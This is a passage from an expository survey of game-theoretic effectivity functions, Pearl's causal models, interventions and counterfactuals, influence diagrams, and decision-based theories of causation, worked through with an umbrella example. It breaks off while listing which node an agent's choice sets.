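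*Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, by Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, gives an example in which two people each choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. There are three outcomes: both hear Bach, both hear Stravinsky, or they go to different concerts. Either person can rule out "both hear Stravinsky" by choosing Bach, or "both hear Bach" by choosing Stravinsky. Together they can force any single outcome, but neither alone can force them to meet or to go to different concerts.

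Pauly built *coalition logic* on this idea. Its formulas combine ordinary statements with expressions of the form [C]φ, which means that coalition C can make φ true at the next step. Each state of the world has its own effectivity function, so these expressions can be nested. For example, [C][D]φ means that C can bring about a state in which D can bring about φ. The logic can therefore describe procedures with several stages, such as a vote on an agenda followed by votes on its items.

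The functions alone also reveal something about who moves. At each step of a game in which players take turns, one player is a local "dictator" whose choice fixes the next state. Pauly shows that this is so exactly when everything that all the players together can force is already within the power of some individual. It sounds as if the condition only rules out gains from cooperation. But if two players each had real power over the next state, they could combine their choices to achieve something that neither could alone, so a single player must hold all of it. (A sequence of such steps need not give anyone control over the final outcome.)

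### From powers back to games

If one can start with a list of powers and construct a game that has exactly those powers, then strategies no longer have to be primitive. Pauly called an effectivity function *playable* if it meets conditions like these:

- A coalition that can force a set can also force any larger set.
- Every coalition can force the set of all outcomes, and none can force the empty set.
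- If one coalition can force X, another can force Y, and they have no members in common, then together they can force an outcome that lies in both.
- If an outcome in X is not inevitable, all players together can force an outcome outside X.

In his representation theorem, Pauly claimed that a function is playable if and only if it is the alpha-effectivity function of some game form. The alpha-effectivity function of any game form is playable, but Goranko and colleagues showed that when there are infinitely many outcomes, some playable functions do not come from any game form.

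In their counterexample, a single player faces the outcomes 0, 1, 2 and so on. She can force any infinite set of numbers but no finite one. The sets that are inevitable whatever she does are those that leave out only finitely many numbers. These powers satisfy all the conditions for playability, but no game form can have them. In a one-player game, each strategy leads to one number, so she could force the set containing only that number, which is finite.

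Goranko and colleagues traced the mistake to the empty coalition. In Pauly's proof, each member of a coalition chooses a strategy that names the set the coalition wants to force. This step fails for the empty coalition, which has no members to name a set. The repair adds the condition that whenever all players together can force a set, they can force some single outcome in it. Playable functions that meet this condition are called *truly playable* and correspond exactly to game forms. An alternative is to keep a playable function and add a player who settles whatever the others leave open. In the counterexample, the original player would choose an infinite set and the added player would choose a number from it.

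The error affects very little of Pauly's work. With finitely many outcomes, every playable function is truly playable, and the formulas valid in coalition logic stay the same. For finite games, one can therefore take powers as primitive and derive a table of strategies from them.

### Differences that guarantees do not show

The table obtained this way is not unique, and games with the same guarantees can differ in important ways. Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026), in *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers*, describe two robots that control a warehouse gate. Robot A can open the gate, close it, or delegate the decision to robot B, which chooses "open" or "close" at the same time as A chooses. In a second version, delegation is broken, and the gate closes if A delegates. In both versions, A can force the gate open or force it closed, and B can force neither. The two versions therefore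 have the same alpha-effective sets, although B's choice can affect the gate only in the first.

Chen and colleagues distinguish them by *actual powers*. An actual power of a coalition is the exact set of outcomes that remain possible once the coalition has acted. If delegation works, the set "open or closed" is an actual power of A, because delegating leaves both possible. If delegation is broken, each of A's actions leads to one outcome, so A lacks this actual power. A can still "force" the set in the alpha sense, but only because anyone who can force the gate open can also force it to be open or closed. Actual powers matter when a group cares about leaving others a choice as well as what it can guarantee for itself.

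For two agents, Chen and colleagues find conditions that exactly characterize which actual powers can arise in a game. They also cover situations in which the assumptions of standard game forms are too strong. For example, two people in a room with one chair can each sit down, but not both at once, so one cell in the table of their actions has no possible outcome. The conditions do not suffice for three or more agents, because coalitions then overlap, and the powers of A with B have to be compatible with those of B with C.

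Alpha-effectivity also assumes that a coalition commits before it knows what the others will do. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies*, Newman, Gerding and colleagues (2026) replace this assumption with a chosen order of moves, in which each agent can respond to everyone who has already moved. In one of their examples, agent B wins if its action matches agent A's. B can guarantee a win by copying A's action if it moves after A, but not if it must commit first.

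In some games, the order in which players choose doesn't affect anyone's power. This holds if, for any coalition and any set of outcomes, either the coalition can force the outcome into the set or the remaining players can keep it out. Newman and colleagues note that tables derived from trees in which players always see earlier moves have this property. The four-column ultimatum table is one of these. Letting the responder choose her column after seeing the offer gives her no new power, because her columns already include every way of reacting to it. In the sealed-envelope version she has only "accept" and "reject", so moving second would give her the power to accept only an even split.

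Newman and colleagues also prove a representation theorem for powers that depend on the order in which agents move. Their proof constructs a game in which each agent first names a number, and the ranking of the numbers determines which of several smaller games they play. An agent who moves later can always name a higher number than the agents before it, and so secure at least the powers that its place in the order should give it.

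The order in this logic can mean either that an agent acts after the others or that it acts at the same time but already knows their strategies. Newman and colleagues prove that the same formulas are true on both readings. Someone who knows only what the agents can guarantee, in the sense of this logic, therefore cannot tell whether an agent moved later or was better informed.

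## Mechanisms, interventions and inferred causal order in Pearl's work, 1988–2000

Game theorists asked how much of a game's order of moves they could recover from a table of plans and payoffs. Judea Pearl worked on a similar problem with records of events. He wanted to know which events cause the others that tend to happen with them, and what would happen if someone intervened to change one. In *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), he used directed acyclic graphs mainly to store probabilities and update them on new evidence. Over the next twelve years, he and his colleagues developed a causal reading of the graphs' arrows, which he set out at length in *Causality* (2000).

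On this reading, each variable has a *mechanism*, a stable process that sets its value. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, traces the idea to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who published causal diagrams in 1921, and to the equation systems of Trygve Haavelmo and Herbert Simon in economics. He does not list game theory as an origin there.

### One equation for each variable

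Galles and Pearl (1997), in *Axioms of causal relevance*, define a causal model as a set of background variables, a set of variables that the model explains, and one function for each explained variable. The function for a variable X_i has the form

x_i = f_i(pa_i, u),

where pa_i stands for the values of some other explained variables and u for the values of the background variables. The variables in pa_i are the *parents*, or direct causes, of X_i, and the model's diagram has an arrow from each of them to X_i. Adding probabilities for the background values makes this a *structural causal model*. Once the background values are fixed, so is everything else, so chance enters the model only through the background.

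To write the umbrella case this way, suppose a researcher has records of many people who set out on days when it rained with probability 0.3. They had all heard a forecast, which was often right. They carried an umbrella with probability 0.9 when it rained and 0.2 when it was sunny. The walker has the same payoffs as these people, but she has heard no forecast and cannot see the weather. A model of the records has three equations:

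- *Weather* is rain if a background factor with probability 0.3 occurs, and sun otherwise.
- *Umbrella* depends on the weather and on a second background factor, a random number between 0 and 1. In rain, the person carries an umbrella if the number is below 0.9, and in sun if it is below 0.2.
- *Payoff* depends on the weather and the umbrella, with the same four values as in the walker's original table.

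The random number stands for everything else that varies between people, including whether the forecast they heard was right. The diagram has an arrow from the weather to the umbrella, and one from each of these to the payoff. The equations give this joint distribution:

| | Rain | Sun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| No umbrella | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The equations in a causal model have a direction, unlike those of ordinary algebra. Rewriting y = 2x as x = y/2 does not change its solutions, but in a causal model the second equation describes a different mechanism, in which y sets x.

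Galles and Pearl also require the equations to have exactly one solution for every combination of background values. Models without loops always meet this condition, and some models with loops do too, such as one in which a product's price depends on demand and demand depends on the price. But a model of two people who each go to whichever concert the other attends would violate it, since they could both end up at Bach or both at Stravinsky. Games with several equilibria therefore don't fit the definition if one writes each player's choice as a response to the other's.

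### Replacing a mechanism

To apply the *intervention* do(X = x) to a model, one replaces the function for X with the equation X = x and leaves the other functions unchanged. Galles and Pearl compare this to connecting a point in an electronic circuit to ground, which sets the voltage there to zero regardless of the gate that used to control it, while the other gates work as before. They argue that people understand ordinary instructions in the same minimal way. For example, a child told to clean his face doesn't ask for a razor or jump into the swimming pool. The economists Robert Strotz and Herman Wold had already proposed in 1960 representing an intervention by "wiping out" an equation.

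If the model has no loops and its background factors are independent of one another, the joint distribution is the usual product of each variable's probability given its parents. Intervening on X_j removes the factor for X_j. This gives the *truncated product formula*:

P(x_1, …, x_n | do(X_j = x*)) = the product of P(x_i | pa_i) over all i ≠ j, if x_j = x*, and 0 otherwise.

One can get the same result by dividing the original probability of each combination in which X_j already equals x* by P(x* | pa_j). In the umbrella records, rain with an umbrella has probability 0.27, and people carry one in rain with probability 0.9. After do(Umbrella = carried), the probability of rain is 0.27/0.9 = 0.3, and that of sun is 0.14/0.2 = 0.7. These are the original probabilities of the weather, because an intervention affects only variables further along the arrows.

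The calculation requires the records and the diagram, but not the functions or the random number between 0 and 1. A researcher can therefore predict the effect of forcing a variable to take some value without having seen anyone do so, provided the diagram is right and the records include the variable's parents.

### Deliberate actions

Pearl needed a new operator because probability theory had no way to represent actions. A joint distribution determines how to revise probabilities after any observation, but not after an action. A low barometer reading is evidence of a storm unless somebody has forced the needle down by hand, but ordinary conditioning treats both cases alike. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 1994) therefore distinguishes a second kind of conditioning, P(y | do(X = x)), the probability of y if someone holds X at x "by deliberate action". Pearl and Moisés Goldszmidt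 had introduced the notation in 1992, and Pearl had used it again in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (1993).

One could instead add the person's handling of the barometer as another variable and condition on that. Decision analysts did something similar in influence diagrams, which have a node for each anticipated decision. Pearl objected that the modeller would have to think of every possible action in advance. Someone repairing a circuit could replace any component or connect any point to a voltage source, and the wiring diagram already implies what would happen in each case. Pearl also pointed out that the probabilities under action A and those under action B do not determine the probabilities if someone does both. In a model built from mechanisms, one can work these out by replacing the equations that each action changes.

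The modeller therefore never lists the actions. Each action is named after the condition it brings about, such as "sprinkler on". A model with ten yes-or-no variables allows 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 interventions, since one can force each variable to "yes", force it to "no" or leave it alone, and the case where all ten are left alone doesn't count. A game theorist, by contrast, has to write down the moves available at each decision point. In *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects*, a chapter of *Causality*, Pearl argues that the main use of causal models is to evaluate actions that nobody anticipated when building the model.

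The 1994 paper also shows how to express an intervention as ordinary conditioning. X is given an extra parent, F, whose values are "idle" and do(x) for each possible x. If F is idle, X follows its usual mechanism, and if F is do(x), X equals x. Conditioning on F = do(x) then has the same effect as replacing the equation for X. Huber argues in *Intervening is Conditioning* that post-intervention probabilities are conditional probabilities of a certain kind. However, F doesn't explain where the intervention comes from, since it has no parents and Pearl allows any probabilities for its values.

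Much of the 1994 paper concerns incomplete records. Pearl gives three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(), each with a condition that one can check on the diagram. The rules allow a researcher to add or drop an observation, to exchange an action for an observation, and to add or drop an action. In his example, an unmeasured gene causes both a craving for nicotine and lung cancer, as the tobacco industry had suggested, while smoking affects cancer only through tar in the lungs. If x is smoking, z is tar and y is cancer, the rules give

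P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′).

The first factor is the effect of smoking on tar. The inner sum is the effect of tar on cancer, calculated separately for smokers and non-smokers and then averaged. Every term on the right can be calculated from records of smoking, tar and cancer, without an experiment or data on the gene. If smoking also affected cancer directly, no such formula would exist. In 2006, two teams proved that the three rules are complete, meaning that they are enough to derive the effect of an intervention whenever the diagram and the records determine it.

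### Acts, actions and the umbrella

In *Causality*, Pearl distinguishes an *act* from an *action*. An act is a person's behavior as seen from outside. It has causes, such as a forecast, and is therefore evidence about them. An action is an option that someone is still weighing. The person compares the consequences of each option, and the reasons people usually choose one or the other are irrelevant to that comparison.

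Pearl uses taxes as an example. Governments change tax rates in response to economic indicators and political pressure, so past rates are evidence about the state of the economy. To predict the effect of a new tax, an economist has to treat the rate as set from outside the system and ignore the pressures behind earlier decisions. Pearl complains that economists usually just average past outcomes at a given tax rate. This works only if past decisions did not respond to anything else in the system.

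The walker would make the same mistake if she simply looked up how people in the records had fared. Of those who carried an umbrella, 0.27/0.41, or about 66 per cent, met rain, so their average payoff was about 0.66 × 6 + 0.34 × 8 = 6.7. Of those who left it at home, only 0.03/0.59, or about 5 per cent, met rain, and their average payoff was about 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Intervening on the umbrella keeps the probability of rain at 0.3 and reverses the advice:

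| | Carry | Leave | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the records | 6.7 | 9.5 | Leave |
| Intervention | 7.4 | 7.0 | Carry |

The people without umbrellas did well because most of them had heard a forecast of sun. Copying their behaviour doesn't give the walker that information.

Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of an option x as

EU(x) = Σ_y P_x(y) U(y),

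where U(y) is the payoff of outcome y and P_x(y) is the probability that y would follow if the agent did x. He observes that decision theorists had studied U at length and P_x much less. Using the ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) for P_x leads to absurd advice. For example, patients would stay away from the doctor in order to lower the probability that they are seriously ill. Pearl uses P(y | do(x)) instead, and this gives the walker her 7.4 and 7.0.

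Those are also the values in the game against nature, where the game theorist assumed that the walker's choice doesn't affect the weather and so gave rain the same probability in both rows. In Pearl's model, the lack of effect follows from the diagram, which has no path along the arrows from the umbrella to the weather.

Pearl claims that causal inference has settled the philosophers' long debate over which probabilities belong in the formula. But the formula works only after someone has decided which mechanism the agent's choice replaces. *Decision theory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes at least three possible mechanisms and points out that Pearl's method does not specify which to use. The choice of mechanism matters in cases such as Newcomb's problem, where someone has predicted what the agent will do.

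An intervention can also depend on what the agent observes. If the agent sees Z and follows a rule g, then

P(y | do(X = g(Z))) = Σ_z P(y | do(X = g(z)), z) P(z).

The last factor is the ordinary probability of z, because Z cannot be an effect of X. The rule g is what game theorists call a strategy. Suppose the people in the records carried an umbrella exactly when they heard a forecast of rain. A walker who hears the same forecast and follows the same rule can expect 0.27 × 6 + 0.14 × 8 + 0.03 × 0 + 0.56 × 10 = 8.34. The forecast is therefore worth 0.94 to her, compared with 1.4 for looking out of the window.

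### Counterfactuals

A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, what payoff would a person who carried an umbrella have received by leaving it at home? Pearl answers such questions in three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Update the probabilities of the background factors on what actually happened. Since this person carried an umbrella, the probability of rain rises from 0.3 to about 0.66.
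2. Replace the mechanism for the umbrella with "left at home".
3. Work out the result in the changed model with the updated probabilities. The expected payoff is about 0.34 × 10 = 3.4.

Leaving the umbrella at home thus has a value of 9.5 for the people who did so, 7.0 for a randomly chosen person made to do it, and 3.4 for the people who in fact carried one. The 7.0 is the average of the other two values, weighted by the sizes of the two groups. People who carried an umbrella were right to do so on average, since they received 6.7 instead of 3.4.

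Other counterfactuals also depend on the exact functions. One example is the probability that someone who carried an umbrella in rain would also have carried it in sun. Under the equations above, her random number must have been below 0.9, and she would have carried the umbrella in sun only if it was below 0.2, so the probability is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. If people instead carried an umbrella in sun when the number was above 0.8, the probabilities of carrying one would still be 0.9 in rain and 0.2 in sun, so the records would look the same. But only numbers between 0.8 and 0.9 would lead to carrying an umbrella in both kinds of weather, and the counterfactual probability would fall to 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. An experiment couldn't distinguish the two rules either, because nobody can observe the same person on the same occasion in both rain and sun.

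Each value of the random number fixes what the person would do in rain and in sun, so it is equivalent to one of the walker's four strategies in game theory. Under the first rule, people "always carry" with probability 0.2, "carry only in rain" with probability 0.7 and "never carry" with probability 0.1. Under the second, the probabilities are 0.1 for "always carry", 0.8 for "carry only in rain" and 0.1 for "carry only in sun". Nash had already noticed that different mixtures of plans can produce the same behaviour, so observing behaviour alone is not enough to answer the question.

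Philosophers had usually followed David Lewis, who held that "if A had been true, C would have been true" is correct if C holds in the possible worlds closest to ours in which A is true. Pearl objects that this leaves the meaning of "closest" almost entirely open. Everyone agrees that if one tile in a row of dominoes had tipped over, the next would have fallen, but the world that otherwise looks most like ours is one in which all the other tiles still stand. Pearl instead judges closeness by the mechanisms one would have to break. Tipping one tile breaks one mechanism, and keeping the next upright would break a second, so the world in which the rest fall is closer.

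The two approaches can differ for "x_1 or x_2". Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, imagines visitors who have eaten badly at the first of three restaurants and wish they had told their taxi driver to pick either of the others. Drivers overall take 80 per cent of visitors to the first restaurant and 10 per cent to each of the others. One version of Lewis's approach keeps the ratio between the other two, so each gets a probability of one half. But if a tenth of the drivers always go to the third restaurant, while the rest go to the first or, one time in nine, to the second, then telling the drivers to avoid the first will presumably send all the rest to the second, which gets 90 per cent of visitors.

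The overall percentages do not show how the driver would choose between x_1 and x_2, so Pearl leaves do(x_1 or x_2) undefined until the modeller specifies this. Pauly's effectivity functions are more permissive because they never require the modeller to specify which outcome in a forced set will result.

### From records to a diagram

All of these calculations start from a known diagram. Pearl and his colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from a joint distribution to the diagrams that could have produced it. They relied on *d-separation*, a test that finds conditional independences in a diagram. A path is any sequence of connected arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set Z of known variables *blocks* a path if either of these conditions holds:

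- The path contains A → B → C or A ← B → C, and B is in Z.
- The path contains A → B ← C, and neither B nor anything further along the arrows from B is in Z. In this pattern, B is a *collider*.

If a set of variables Z blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given Z in every distribution that fits the diagram. In Pearl's standard example, the season affects both rain and a garden sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement and make it slippery. Rain and the sprinkler are independent given the season. But they are dependent if we also know that the pavement is slippery, because ruling out the sprinkler then makes rain more likely.

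Colliders make it possible to infer causal direction. Suppose two people toss fair coins, and a bell rings if at least one coin lands heads. A stranger has the results in three columns, A, B and C, with no times and no indication that C is the bell. The stranger finds that A and B are independent, but that each is related to C. Among the rounds in which the bell rang, the first coin landed heads two thirds of the time. It always did so when the second coin landed tails, but only half the time when the second landed heads, so A and B are related once C is known.

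Four diagrams connect C to both A and B without connecting A to B directly. In three of them, A → C → B, A ← C ← B and A ← C → B, knowing C makes A and B independent. In the stranger's data, A and B are independent but become dependent once C is known, which fits only the fourth diagram, A → C ← B. The stranger can conclude from observation alone that the coins affect the bell.

This argument assumes that the data contain no coincidences. A bell that affects the coins could also produce exactly the same data. In this version, the bell rings with probability 3/4. If it is silent, both coins land tails. If it rings, the first coin lands heads with probability 2/3. The second coin then lands heads with probability 1/2 if the first landed heads, and always lands heads if the first landed tails. Each of the four combinations has probability 1/4, just as before.

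In this version, the coins are independent only because the numbers balance. If the bell rings with probability 0.8 instead, each coin lands heads with probability 0.53, and both land heads with probability 0.27, not the 0.28 that independence would require. In the ordinary version, the coins remain independent however much either is bent. Pearl called this property *stability*, and others call it *faithfulness*. A distribution is stable if all its independences follow from the diagram rather than from exact numerical values. Pearl also preferred the *minimal* diagram, the one compatible with the fewest distributions. The diagram with arrows between all three variables fits any data, so no observation could refute it.

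Stability fails, for example, if the bell rings when two fair coins match. The ringing is then independent of each coin taken separately, even though both coins affect it. Each column relates to the other two in the same way, so the stranger cannot tell which is the bell. The problem disappears if each coin lands heads with probability 0.6, because the bell then rings with probability 0.6 when the first coin lands heads and 0.4 when it lands tails.

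Causal effects rarely cancel exactly in nature, but systems with goals can make them cancel. A good heating system, for example, keeps a room at the same temperature in all weather, so the temperature doesn't vary with the weather even though the weather affects it. The assumption that effects don't cancel exactly is therefore least safe for some of the systems that a theory of agents is meant to describe.

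Even with stability, the data are usually consistent with several diagrams. Thomas Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two diagrams fit exactly the same distributions if and only if they connect the same pairs of variables and share every collider whose two parents have no arrow between them. Such diagrams are *Markov equivalent*. For example, the chain from rain to wet pavement to muddy shoes is equivalent to its reverse, from muddy shoes to wet pavement to rain.

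The umbrella records have the same problem. Every pair among weather, umbrella and payoff has an arrow, so all six ways of ordering the three variables fit the records equally well. If the arrow ran from the umbrella to the weather, carrying an umbrella would bring rain. Intervention and conditioning would then give the same values, 6.7 and 9.5, and the walker should leave the umbrella at home. More records of the same kind would not show which advice is right, so she has to know already that umbrellas don't cause rain. Pearl (2001) makes the general point that statistics can predict events as long as conditions stay the same, but predicting the effects of a change also requires knowledge of how the data came about.

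The method for inferring causal order also takes the variables as given. If the data table has three columns, the algorithm can only arrange arrows between those three variables. Some algorithms allow for hidden variables, but the researcher still chooses which variables to measure. Garrabrant later used finite factored sets to try to remove the assumption that the variables are given.

### Who intervenes?

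A later framework can use Pearl's theory of interventions without his theory of inferring causal order from data, or vice versa, though finding agents by experiment would require both. Interventions require a causal diagram, but it need not be inferred from data, so they suit models in which the modeller already knows who decides what, such as causal diagrams of games. *Measure-Theoretic Causality* describes a robot that treats its own actions as interventions, even if a fixed rule computes them from its inputs. Inferring causal order requires a joint distribution but no agent, and finite factored sets can use this part of Pearl's work. Cartesian frames contain no probabilities and so give no basis for such inference, but comparing an agent's options in a fixed environment resembles changing one mechanism and leaving the rest alone.

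A structural causal model is defined by its variables, its functions and the probabilities of the background factors. Pearl uses these to derive the diagram, the joint distribution, the effects of interventions and the counterfactuals. The model has no players or payoffs of its own. The utilities in the 2021 formula come from outside the model, and the umbrella model treats "payoff" as an ordinary variable, without indicating that anyone wants it to be high. The equation for the umbrella has the same form as one for a thermostat. The model permits both do(Weather = sun) and do(Umbrella = carried), although the walker can do only the second, so it does not contain enough information to determine what an agent can do.

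Two of the primitives remain controversial. The truncated product formula requires independent background factors, and philosophers still disagree about why methods that assume this succeed. Papineau's *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (2025) offers an explanation in terms of systems of laws whose outside inputs are independent. Janzing and Garrido Mejia, in *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions* (2024), point out that the definition of intervention is circular. An action counts as an intervention on X only if it affects other variables solely through X, but checking this already requires a causal model. They propose starting from elementary actions instead.

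Pearl treats actions as coming from outside the theory. His diagrams do not include whoever sets the variable F to do(x), and his models give that person no mechanism or background factors. He accepts that the scientist chooses where the model ends, and that this choice makes it possible to speak of causes at all. He argues that a model of the entire universe would contain no interventions, and therefore no causality, because the person who intervenes would be part of the model.

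## Where the deciding agent sits in a causal graph, 1981–2017

Decision analysts put the decision-maker into their diagrams before Pearl wrote about interventions. In 1981, Ronald Howard and James Matheson described the *influence diagram*, a directed acyclic graph with three kinds of node. Chance nodes stand for uncertain variables, decision nodes for choices, and a utility node for the decision-maker's payoff. An arrow's meaning depends on the kind of node it points to, as Heckerman and Shachter explain in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995). An arrow into a decision node means the decision-maker will know the variable at its tail when she decides, while an arrow into a chance node means only that the node's probabilities may depend on the variable at the tail.

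The umbrella case needs a chance node for the weather, a decision node for the umbrella and a utility node for the payoff, with arrows from the weather and the umbrella to the payoff. If the walker looks out of the window first, another arrow runs from the weather to the umbrella. This arrow has the same effect as splitting her information set in the game tree, and her best expected payoff rises from 7.4 to 8.8. In Pearl's model of the records, an arrow between the same two nodes meant that the weather influenced what people did, but here it means only that the walker knows the weather. The analyst still has to work out what she should do.

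A decision node therefore has no mechanism and no probabilities. If the decision-maker chooses d, the joint distribution of the chance variables is

P(x_1, …, x_n | d) = the product of P(x_i | pa_i) over all chance variables.

Pearl's truncated product formula looks the same as the formula for an influence diagram, but Pearl gets it by deleting a factor, absent from influence diagrams, that describes how people normally behave.

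Arrows between chance nodes record probabilities, not causes, so an analyst can draw the arrow between a forecast and the weather in either direction. This is enough for choosing among the listed options, but it does not define a cause. Some researchers took choice as primitive and derived causation from it. Others started from causation and treated a choice as an intervention, so they had to decide which node the agent intervenes on.

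### Causes defined from choices

David Heckerman and Ross Shachter objected to starting from interventions, as Pearl did. Suppose someone gives a man a large sum of money and tells him that it is stolen. This is an intervention on his wealth alone only if the theft doesn't bother him. If it does, the gift also affects his happiness directly. One therefore has to know what causes what before one can recognise an intervention, which is the circularity that Janzing and Garrido Mejia pointed out again in 2024. Heckerman and Shachter instead started from Savage's acts, states and consequences, and reached a definition of cause in four steps:

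1. The decision-maker lists acts, consequences and states of the world, such that an act and a state together determine the consequence. For a smoker who can continue or quit, and who may or may not get cancer, there are four states: cancer either way, cancer only if he continues, cancer only if he quits, and no cancer either way. Nobody can observe the true state, because nobody can both continue and quit.
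2. A variable is *unresponsive* to the decision if, in each state that the decision-maker considers possible, it has the same value whatever she does.
3. A variable X is unresponsive *in states limited by* Y if, in each possible state, any two acts that give Y the same value also give X the same value.
4. The variables in a set C are *causes* of X with respect to the decision if X is unresponsive in states limited by C, and this stops being true if one removes any variable from C.

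Their main example is a doctor who recommends a drug or advises against it. The patient then takes it or not, and recovers or not, so each act has four possible consequences. A state specifies the consequence of each act, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 states. The doctor rules out the four in which her advice changes whether the patient recovers without changing whether he takes the drug. In the other twelve, her advice can affect his recovery only through the drug, so taking the drug is a cause of recovery with respect to her advice.

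The patient may take the drug only when the doctor recommends it, only when she advises against it, always, or never. These match the walker's four strategies when she can see the weather, with the doctor's advice in place of the weather. Heckerman and Shachter call a variable that records this pattern of responses a *mapping variable*.

Suppose the walker's only decision is whether to carry the umbrella. Under this definition, her decision is a cause of whether she gets wet, because in rain she stays dry only with the umbrella. Surprisingly, the rain is not a cause. Apart from the decision itself, only variables that respond to the decision can be causes, and carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather. Rain can count as a cause only if the model includes a decision that would change it, such as seeding the clouds. Heckerman and Shachter accept this and allow imaginary decisions that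 nobody could carry out.

They consider it an advantage that causes depend on the available decisions. For example, someone might believe that changing an embryo's sex chromosomes at conception would change the person's risk of breast cancer, but that a sex-change operation at birth would not. Whether sex causes breast cancer then depends on which change one has in mind. A less attractive consequence is that two variables can cause each other. If a person bets on a coin toss, "the bet matches the coin" and "the person wins" are always true together, so each causes the other. This symmetry disappears if the person tossing the coin might cheat.

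Interventions can now be defined by how variables respond to decisions. A decision is a *direct intervention* on X if X responds to it and every other variable is unresponsive to it in states limited by X. Paying a patient a small sum to take a drug is a direct intervention on whether he takes it. A large payment may not be, because he could spend the money on better health care. Pearl's equations follow as a special case when each variable has exactly one decision, which either sets the variable directly or leaves it alone. His background factor for a variable is then its mapping variable, which records how the variable would respond to each combination of its causes. Pearl usually assumed that these factors were independent, but the derivation doesn't require this.

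The derivation still relies on some causal assumptions. A state such as "cancer only if he continues" already describes what each act would lead to. Heckerman and Shachter assume that people can judge whether an outcome would be the same whatever they chose, and report that decision-makers are comfortable with such questions. They show that a general notion of cause can be built from the much narrower notion of what would follow from each of one person's options.

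The definition also explains why an ordinary influence diagram is not a causal diagram. Choosing heads or tails on a fair coin is a cause of whether the bet wins, but it doesn't change the probability of winning, so an influence diagram needs no arrow from the choice to the result. To make the diagram causal, every variable that responds to a decision must be a fixed function of its parents. The coin then needs its own node, and the result depends on both the coin and the bet. Heckerman and Shachter had introduced a class of diagrams for representing cause, called "causal influence diagrams", in *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (1994). The name now usually refers to Pearl's causal networks with decision and utility nodes added.

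### Actions without probabilities

The statistician Philip Dawid also takes choice as primitive, but he doesn't use unobservable states. In work from 2002 onwards, and more fully in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2020), he starts from an agent who can freely choose among several actions. For each action a, she has a probability distribution P_a over what would happen if she took it, and to decide she only has to compare these distributions. A cause is something that one can manipulate from outside, a notion Dawid calls "an undefined primitive". In the coin bet, both options give the same probability of winning, so on this approach the bet has no effect on winning, whereas Heckerman and Shachter call it a cause.

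Agents often have to learn these distributions from records of other people. Dawid therefore uses a variable like Pearl's F, which he calls a *regime indicator*, to show whether someone set a patient's treatment or nobody interfered. He credits Pearl with pioneering such variables and is puzzled that Pearl soon largely abandoned them. Unlike Pearl, he does not assign probabilities to the indicator, because the decision-maker sets it.

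The simplest assumption that makes records useful is that the outcome is independent of F once we know the treatment. This fails for the umbrella records, because people who chose to carry an umbrella did worse than a randomly chosen person would if made to carry one. But the probability of rain doesn't depend on F, and neither does the payoff once we know the weather and whether the person carried an umbrella. Together, these two weaker conditions give the correct answer, 7.4. For Dawid, conditions like these are the entire causal content of a diagram. An arrow from Z to X need not mean that Z causes X, since the two may just share a cause.

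Dawid also gives his own umbrella example, in which the agent loses 1 if she gets wet and nothing otherwise. The outcome variable is the rain, which the umbrella cannot affect, so he doubts that this is a causal problem.

The 2020 version of Dawid's theory also distinguishes the treatment a person intends to take from the one he actually receives. The intention can be informative even if it isn't carried out. For example, someone who meant to carry an umbrella but had to leave it at home had probably still heard a forecast of rain. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, welcome this change and point out that the theory now counts a model as causal only if a variable for the intention exists, a stronger commitment than Dawid made in 2002. The intention becomes a variable with probabilities, while the decision remains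 outside the model.

### The charge of circularity

In 1993, the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price similarly defended explaining causation in terms of agency. On their *agency theory*, event A causes event B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. An obvious objection is that "bringing about" is itself a causal notion, so the definition is circular if people need the concept of cause to understand agency.

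Menzies and Price replied by comparing causation to colour. Defining red things as those that look red to normal observers in normal conditions isn't circular, because a child can learn what "looks red" means from examples, without a prior definition of "red". In the same way, everyone has experience from an early age of doing one thing and thereby achieving another, so they can learn what "bringing about" means from their own actions. *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (Price, 2014) explains that "experience" here has the sense it has in an advertisement for someone with teaching experience, where the employer wants a person who has taught rather than one who has watched lessons.

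Price still thinks this reply works as an account of how people acquire the concept of causation, but he concedes that it would not satisfy someone who wants to know what the world must contain for there to be causes. To that person, explaining causation by agency would be circular, because agency is itself a kind of causation. He now prefers to ask why creatures like us came to talk about causes. A theorist can use causal language to answer this question, as long as her answer doesn't require those creatures to have had causal language already.

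Critics also objected that the theory cannot handle causes beyond anyone's control, such as the earth's movement around the sun, which causes the seasons. Heckerman and Shachter's imaginary decisions offer one way around this objection. *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018) argues that our experience as agents still cannot fully account for when people speak of causes, particularly when they describe individual events. The theory also places a practical constraint on later models, because anyone who defines causes by what agents can do cannot then define agents by causal tests without circularity.

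### Which node does a choice set?

If causation comes first, the modeller already has a causal diagram, and choosing means setting one of its nodes. The agent must then treat that node as unrelated to everything except its effects, so it matters a great deal which node she sets. Anna Salamon's 2009 essay *Decision theory* describes three candidates:

- the agent's act, such as her hand reaching for a box;
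- her physical make-up, meaning the circuitry between her senses and her movements;
- the output of the algorithm that she carries out, which other people or machines could carry out as well.

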